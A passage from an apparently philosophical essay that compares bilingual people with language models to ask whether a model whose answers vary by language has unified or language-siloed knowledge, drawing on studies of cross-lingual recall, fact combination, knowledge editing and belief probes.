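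A supporter of Radford could reply that Rose and Schaffer have saved the rule by treating belief as little more than stored information. Who is right hardly matters for judging bilinguals, because both sides agree that Kate knows the date. Rose and Schaffer quote Radford's summary of his case, "He remembers, so he knows," and their reasons are similar to his. Kate once learned the date, and that is why she wrote the right answer.

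By this standard, Irina knows when her grandparents married even if she is slow to say so in English, and probably even if she needs a hint. The photograph would not help a stranger, so it must be reminding her of something she learned. Her case is less clear than Kate's, because Kate needed no help.

Conflicting answers are harder to judge. Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel also asked about Juliet, a professor who has good evidence that athletes do as well as her other students, and says so, but treats them as less intelligent. Of those surveyed, 63% said she knew the athletes were equally capable, and 23% said she believed it. Many people will evidently say someone knows something even when some of their behaviour conflicts with it. But Juliet gives the right answer when asked, whereas Irina sincerely gives the wrong date in English, so fewer people would probably say Irina knows the right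 one.

### Recovery, combination and correction

These theories differ most over what to call a belief, and less over what people can do with information that we would ordinarily say they know. People can recover such information, use it together with other things they know, and correct it if it turns out to be wrong.

To know the date, Irina doesn't have to recall it immediately or in every situation. She can recall it through Russian or with a hint, as long as the hint doesn't give the answer away. If her friend says "It was 1951, wasn't it?" and she agrees, she may just be agreeing to be polite. Her agreement would be stronger evidence that she knows the date if she also rejected 1950 and 1952.

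The friend could test whether she can combine the date with other information by telling her in English that her grandparents moved to Leningrad in 1960, and then asking how long after the wedding this was. If she says nine years, she has combined something she learned in Russian with something she learned in English. Pierre can't combine what he believes about *Londres* with what he believes about London, which is a large part of why it is so hard to say what he thinks of the city.

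But people often fail to combine things they clearly know. One of Egan's friends was watching television when the power went out and decided to check email upstairs instead, on a computer that also had no power. We would still say the friend knew that computers need electricity. Knowledge seems to require that a person can combine information, perhaps after a moment's thought or a reminder, but not that they do so every time it would be useful.

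The clearest way to tell whether two answers depend on the same information is to correct one and check the other. Suppose Irina finds a document in English showing that the wedding was in 1952, not 1951. If she says 1952 the next time someone asks in Russian, the correction has carried over to Russian. If she keeps saying 1951 in Russian, even after a reminder, she has probably been storing the date separately in each language. A single lapse would not show this, because people repeat old answers out of habit.

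Kripke remarks that we blame people more for contradicting themselves than for being wrong, since anyone can in principle notice and correct a contradiction. So if Irina gives conflicting dates, her friend could show her both answers and see what she does. If she drops 1953 at once and can say why, most of us would say that she knew the date and made a slip in English. If she can't tell which date is right, she doesn't now know the date in either language, and we have reason to doubt that she knew it before.

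## Does the human case support attributing unified knowledge to a model?

When a model names the right country in Arabic and the wrong one in English, it is tempting to conclude that it has the fact only in Arabic. Aggarwal and colleagues conclude something like this, writing that models often store facts in "language-specific silos". The research on bilinguals suggests an argument for being more careful:

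1. What bilinguals recall depends partly on the language of the question.
2. We still credit them with unified knowledge.
3. Language models resemble bilinguals in the relevant respects.
4. So the fact that a model's answers depend on language does not, by itself, rule out unified knowledge.

The human case alone refutes the general rule that any person or model whose answers vary with language has separate bodies of knowledge. Someone could accept this and still insist that models' answers vary in a different way, so the comparison with models also matters.

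We would doubt that Irina, who speaks Russian and English, knows when her grandparents married if she stood by a different date in each language, but not if she were only slow to recall the date in one of them or needed a hint. A model that gets a question with a single answer right in one language and wrong in another looks more like the Irina who stands by two dates. The human case supports attributing unified knowledge to the model only if the wrong answer turns out to be a slip or a failure of recall.

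Even if the argument works, it does not show that any model has unified knowledge. Suppose we pass written questions in Russian and English behind a curtain, and some of the answers we get back disagree. They could come from a bilingual such as Irina, or from two strangers who speak one language each. The disagreement doesn't rule out Irina, but it is hardly evidence for her. To find out, we could offer a hint, ask something that requires facts from both languages, or correct an answer in one language and ask again in the other. Researchers have tried versions of all three tests on models.

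### Can a model recover a missing answer?

Irina could retrieve the date by recalling it in Russian and translating it. Diskind, Trainin and colleagues (2026) had models do the same in *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge*. They used Goldman and colleagues' questions, whose facts come from a single language's Wikipedia, and about 18,000 questions from the CLIKE set, whose facts appear on Wikipedia in every tested language. The instructions were always in the language of the question. For example, a model given a Japanese question might be instructed in Japanese to translate the question into English, answer it, and translate the answer back.

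The table shows how many percentage points each method added to the score for answering directly.

| What the model did before answering | General facts (CLIKE) | Facts from one language's Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoned in the language of the question | 7 | 6 |
| Translated the question into English | 12 | 9 |
| Considered where the fact came from, then chose a language to reason in | 16 | 15 |

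Direct answers to the CLIKE questions were right 54.6% of the time, and answers after choosing a language were right 70.4% of the time. The method therefore recovered about a third of the missing answers:

(70.4 − 54.6)/(100 − 54.6) ≈ 0.35.

Extra reasoning alone doesn't explain the improvement, since the same amount of reasoning in the original language helped less than half as much. The model also didn't need to be told the right language. On the facts from one language's Wikipedia, it scored 53.1% when it chose the language itself and 51.0% when the prompt named the source's language.

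However, someone who thinks a model's knowledge is siloed by language would also expect these results, because reasoning in Japanese would be a good way to reach separately stored Japanese facts. The model could contain two separate systems, one of which has learned to pass difficult questions to the other. Irina would also probably think of trying Russian without being told to.

A stricter test uses a hint that doesn't change the language the model reasons in. Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Struggle to Transfer Parametric Knowledge Across Scripts*, gave three models the most important name in each question, spelled as in the question's source language. The models nearly always reasoned in English, with or without the name. The hint raised scores by an average of 2.1 percentage points when the question and the source used different scripts, and by 0.5 when they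 used the same one. In the largest Qwen3 model, the score across scripts rose from 26.1% to 28.6%, compared with 32.7% within a script.

The models evidently had some answers that they could not otherwise give. But the gain is small, and part of it may have little to do with memory. A monastery's name can become ambiguous in another alphabet, so a model may fail because it can't identify which monastery the question is about rather than because it can't recall the answer.

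### Can it combine facts across languages?

If a bilingual person can draw a conclusion from one fact learned in Russian and another learned in English, the two facts are probably part of one body of knowledge. Before testing a model for the same ability, it helps to measure how well it combines facts within a single language, as a baseline.

In *Bridge Routing Heads*, Kim, Choe and colleagues (2026) asked for facts such as the capital of tennis player Rod Laver's country. To answer, the model had to get from Laver to Australia and then to Canberra. The researchers kept only questions for which the model could give both facts separately in the same language and could not reach the answer by a shortcut. The table shows Llama 3.1 70B's results.

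| Language | Questions with both facts known | Right answers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 10,059 | 3,538 | 35% |
| Korean | 7,106 | 2,467 | 35% |
| Spanish | 7,967 | 2,653 | 33% |
| Japanese | 6,982 | 2,290 | 33% |
| Chinese | 6,672 | 1,981 | 30% |

Even in English, when the model had both facts, it failed to combine them about two-thirds of the time. Of the 4,639 questions it failed in Korean, it got only 519 right in English. Most of these failures are therefore weak evidence about whether its knowledge is divided by language, and are more like the lapse of Egan's friend during the power cut.

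Some failures did depend on language, and Kim and colleagues could often reverse them. They identified attention heads (components that move information from one part of a text to another) that carry the intermediate answer ("Australia") to the final step. Strengthening these heads corrected the answers to up to 51.7% of the questions that a model had got right in English and wrong in another language. The researchers tried this only on failures, so we don't know how many right answers it would have made wrong.

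One group of these heads served all five languages, and individual languages also had their own groups, which hardly overlapped. The idea that knowledge of several languages must sit in either one store or separate ones is evidently too simple for models as well as for people.

The model could already give both facts in these questions in the language of the question. *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* (2026) comes closer to mixing languages. The researchers gave Gemma-3-27B two documents, the first containing the intermediate answer and the second the final one. They scored each of its answers from 0 to 100 by how many words it shared with the right answer. The model averaged 44.9 with both documents in the language of the question and 45.2 with the first document in another language, so linking facts across languages did not lower its score.

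The score fell to 42.1 when only the second document was in another language. In that case the model had to translate the final answer, so the small loss may come from how it worded the answer.

But these facts were in the prompt, so the model did not have to remember them. A fuller test would use facts from training, such as the fact that Tobias Meister dubs Brad Pitt in German. If a model correctly answers an English question about where the actor Meister dubs was born, it has probably used a fact from German sources in an English inference.

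### Does a correction carry over?

Researchers can correct a model through its prompt, by training it further, or by editing its weights directly. Information in the prompt usually carries over well between languages. Ki and colleagues tested this with WALDO, a set of about 12,000 questions on facts that contributors had added to Wikipedia in French, Chinese, Japanese, Korean or Bengali but not in English. All the facts were too recent to have been in the models' training data. Each model received the English article and the one in the other language. Changing the language of the question made little difference to the leading models, but three small models scored 12 to 18 percentage points lower when the question was in English.

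When the researchers planted a conflicting version of the fact in the English article, models now tended to give the answer from the article in the language of the question. On average, they gave the non-English article's answer 55.7 percentage points more often when the question was in that article's language than when it was in English. Swapping the two versions did not change this tendency. GPT-5.5 then gave the English article's answer 76.5% of the time when asked in English and 20.4% of the time when asked in the other language.

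An earlier experiment with invented documents, reported in *Faux Polyglot* (Sharma, Murray and Xiao, 2024), found a milder preference. Models took their answer from the document in the question's language 42% of the time and from the other document about 30% of the time. Fewer than 9% of answers drew on both.

The models in WALDO were given both accounts whatever the language of the question, but their answers still varied with that language. Different answers therefore don't show that a model has different information to draw on in each language. WALDO supports this modest conclusion more directly than the human case does.

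The same result makes it harder to attribute unified knowledge to models, because a person who has read two conflicting articles should notice the conflict, or at least choose the same article each time. The Russian-English bilinguals who read two reports of a robbery did not favour the one in the language of the test. However, they judged details one at a time and did not have to choose between conflicting versions.

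The models' preference looks more like a tendency that training can change than a limit on what they can do. A little training against it reduced the gap in three open models from about 60 percentage points to less than 2.

Information in the prompt lasts only as long as the conversation, so further training is closer to what happens when a person learns something. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) describes a model that learned facts in English after researchers had removed every mention of the facts' subjects from its Persian training text. When they asked about these facts in Persian, the model's transfer score was 39.9%. They put the floor for accuracy at 26%, so lucky guesses may account for part of the score. They conclude that some of what the model learned in English was accessible in Persian but most was not. The facts were also new to the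 model, so it had no earlier answer to replace.

### Editing a fact in one language

In *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing*, Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) edited two small models directly to replace old answers with new ones. The table shows how often English edits succeeded in Llama-3.1-8B with two editing methods on one set of facts. An edit counted as successful if the model then gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one.

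| Method | English | German | Hindi | Urdu | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 97% | 90% | 59% | 54% | 58% |
| ROME | 51% | 73% | 50% | 47% | 34% |

AlphaEdit almost always worked in English and usually in German, but its success rate in the other three languages was not far above 50%. Even those rates may overstate its success, because a model that never had the original fact in Urdu could have ranked the new answer above the original before the edit. ROME's results are harder to interpret because its English edits succeeded more often in German than in English.

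These methods treat part of the model as a lookup table. A subject's name produces a pattern of numbers, called a key, and the table returns another pattern. An edit changes what the table returns for the English key. A question in another language produces a different key, so only a fraction of the change, α, takes effect. With ROME, α at the edited layer averaged 0.21 for German and 0.025 for Hindi.

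The correction may also be the wrong one for the other language. Verma and colleagues calculated the change that an edit made directly in that language would require. They split it into a part in the same direction as the English change, γ*r*₁, and a part at right angles to it, *r*⊥, which no English edit can supply. Relative to the size of the English change, the squared shortfall is

(γ − α)² + (|*r*⊥|/|*r*₁|)².

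The averages give about 0.07 + 0.83 = 0.90 for German and 0.04 + 0.81 = 0.85 for Hindi. In both languages, nearly all the shortfall comes from the perpendicular part.

Verma and colleagues regard this part as the main obstacle, but it can't explain why edits reach German more often than Hindi, because German's shortfall is no smaller. The size of the shortfall also correlated only weakly (0.10 to 0.22) with how much worse an English edit did than a direct one. Training to make the keys more alike raised α for Hindi to 0.62, but the success rate barely moved, from 49.6% to 50.2%.

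An edit that changes a model's answers in one language but not in another does not prove that the model stores the fact twice. The edit may have changed only how the model retrieves a single shared copy in the first language. Verma and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not rule out shared representations, and that the layers they edit may not be where the model retrieves the fact.

Successful edits are more informative. When English edits also change the German answer nine times out of ten, the two answers must depend on something shared, even if it is only a name spelled the same in both languages.

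### What would count as a belief?

If knowledge requires belief, we also have to ask whether models believe anything. *Are language models rational?* (2024) sets out an easy argument that they do. A model that can name the capital of France seems to know it, and knowledge is a kind of belief. But a false belief is defective, while some other states can represent the world without being defective when they are false. A model's states may be of this other kind, because developers first train models to predict text, and repeating a common mistake can be a good prediction.

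Some criteria for belief depend only on behaviour. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) uses one similar to Schwitzgebel's, on which a model believes an answer if it consistently gives it when asked directly. A model that names Canada's capital as "Ottawa" in English and "Toronto" in Chinese would not count as believing either answer, unless we applied the criterion to one language at a time.

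*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) discusses a more flexible criterion from Goldstein and Lederman. A system has certain beliefs and desires if we can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it is rational and has them. We could then ask whether a single set of beliefs predicts a model's answers in every language about as well as a separate set for each language. On Aggarwal and colleagues' questions about countries, a single set would predict Llama-3-70B's answers fairly well. It would do much worse for the smaller Llama-3-8B, which made many more errors when the question wasn't in the country's own language.

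Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose that a model's internal representation is belief-like to the extent that it is accurate, coherent, uniform and in use. Uniformity means that the model represents its beliefs in the same way across domains. This requirement extends naturally to languages, although a language is not quite a domain. If a model represented statements as true in quite different ways in English and Greek, it would be hard to say that its answers in the two languages expressed the same belief.

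Zoumpoulidi, Xiros and Paraskevopoulos (2026) come close to testing this in *More Capable, Less Faithful*. They gave four models maths problems in English, French and Greek, and gave two others problems in English and one other language. Many of the problems were unsolvable because essential information was missing or contradictory. For each model, they trained probes, which are simple classifiers that predict from the model's internal numbers whether a problem is solvable. A single probe for all the languages did at least as well as a separate probe for each, so the internal signal was largely the same across languages.

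The models' written verdicts often differed from this signal. On unsolvable problems, Gemma-4-31B's verdict agreed with the probe only 27% of the time in English and 29% in Greek. When the prompt allowed the model to answer that a problem had no solution, agreement rose to 76% and 79%, a far larger difference than the one between languages.

However, the probe learned to predict whether problems were actually solvable, which may differ from what the model "believed". It could also have picked up information that the model never used, so the experiment is better evidence that the information is represented uniformly across languages than that the model uses it. Judging a problem in the prompt also differs from remembering a fact from training.

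### Silos or a shared store?

Aggarwal and colleagues are right that small models, in particular, often can't use a fact outside the language associated with it. But they measured answers, not storage. Their score for how well knowledge transfers is

2 × (1/(1 + *d*) − 1/2),

where *d* is the difference between a model's error rate in a country's own language and its error rate in other languages. If there is no difference, the score is a perfect 1. As they point out, a model that is equally bad in both cases gets full marks. So would a model with 13 separate silos that each contained every fact. Conversely, a single store that was harder to search in some languages would get a low score.

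Wang and colleagues argue, using evidence from inside the model, that it finds the answer in a form shared across languages and then loses it while putting it into words. This view explains some errors well. It explains Bandarkar and colleagues' results less well, because their models reasoned in English and still did worse on facts from sources in other scripts. If this view is right, changing a fact's shared form should also change the answer in every language. Edits made in English often don't do this, though they may not change the shared form.

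The two views are incompatible only if models store every fact in the same way. A model could store the capital of Canada, which appears in its training data in many languages, in a form shared across those languages, while a fact from a single German article remains tied to German names and phrases.

### Do people earn the credit in another way?

A critic could accept that models sometimes recover answers, combine facts and carry over corrections, but still reject the comparison with people. Kang and Kim contrast models with multilingual people, who can learn something in one language and express it in another. We credit Irina with unified knowledge because she translates for her relatives, notices when she has said something odd, and corrects it, not because of her scores in a memory experiment. The woman who gave her old apartment number noticed and corrected herself almost at once.

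Models seem to do less of this. Diskind and colleagues had a model work through a question in one language and then in another within the same response, and its answer stayed the same in 99% of cases. The model may have just translated its first answer without reconsidering the question.

When the model answered each CLIKE question from scratch in each of 13 languages, at least one answer was right for 86.3% of the questions, but the most common answer was right for only 72.3%. Some of those right answers were probably luck, because 13 attempts in the language of the question included a right answer for 76.1% of the questions. Even so, the right answer was often among the model's answers without being the most common one.

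This comparison is a little unfair to models. A model in a new conversation has no access to the answer it gave in another language, and a person who had forgotten yesterday's conversation would not notice a contradiction either. A fairer test would be to show the model both of its answers and ask it in each language which is right. If it usually chose the right answer in both languages, it would have done much of what the woman with the apartment number did.

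Given this objection, we cannot infer that a model has unified knowledge just because its answers follow patterns similar to people's. But a model's inconsistent answers alone should not rule out unified knowledge either. If we credit people with unified knowledge because they correct their slips, then the slips alone did not rule it out for them.

### One fact, two answers

In Wang and colleagues' example, LLaMA2 gave Ottawa as the capital of Canada in English and Toronto in Chinese. The table shows what we might expect to find next in a model like this, depending on what has gone wrong.

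| Further observation | It has the fact but loses it in the wording | It has the fact but can't easily retrieve it in Chinese | It has separate information in each language |
|---|---|---|---|
| The middle layers during the Chinese question | "Ottawa" | No clear answer | "Toronto", or no clear answer |
| A Chinese question about which province lies across the river from the capital | Quebec | Quebec, but only after a hint | A wrong answer, even after a hint |
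| The Chinese answer after training on English reports that the capital has moved to Winnipeg | No longer Toronto | Winnipeg, perhaps after a hint | Still Toronto |
| Its choice in each language when it can see both answers | Ottawa both times | Ottawa both times | Ottawa in English, Toronto in Chinese |

Wang and colleagues made the first of these observations and found "Ottawa" in the middle layers, which suggests that LLaMA2 had the answer but failed to put it into words. Relying on this alone would be risky, because a word can appear in those layers without having much influence on the answer.

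Asking the original Chinese question several times would also help. If the model answers Toronto, then Vancouver, then Montreal, it is guessing in Chinese, and we shouldn't credit it with a separate false belief. If it also answers Toronto when we reword the English question, language is not the main cause of the error.

Suppose the model went on to answer Quebec in Chinese, changed its Chinese answer after the English reports, and chose Ottawa both times. We would have much the same grounds for saying that it knows the capital of Canada as for saying that Irina knows when her grandparents married. If it still said Toronto in Chinese after the English reports, and kept choosing Toronto in Chinese with both answers in view, we would have to say that it can give the right answer in English but not in Chinese, because saying simply that it knows the capital would be misleading.
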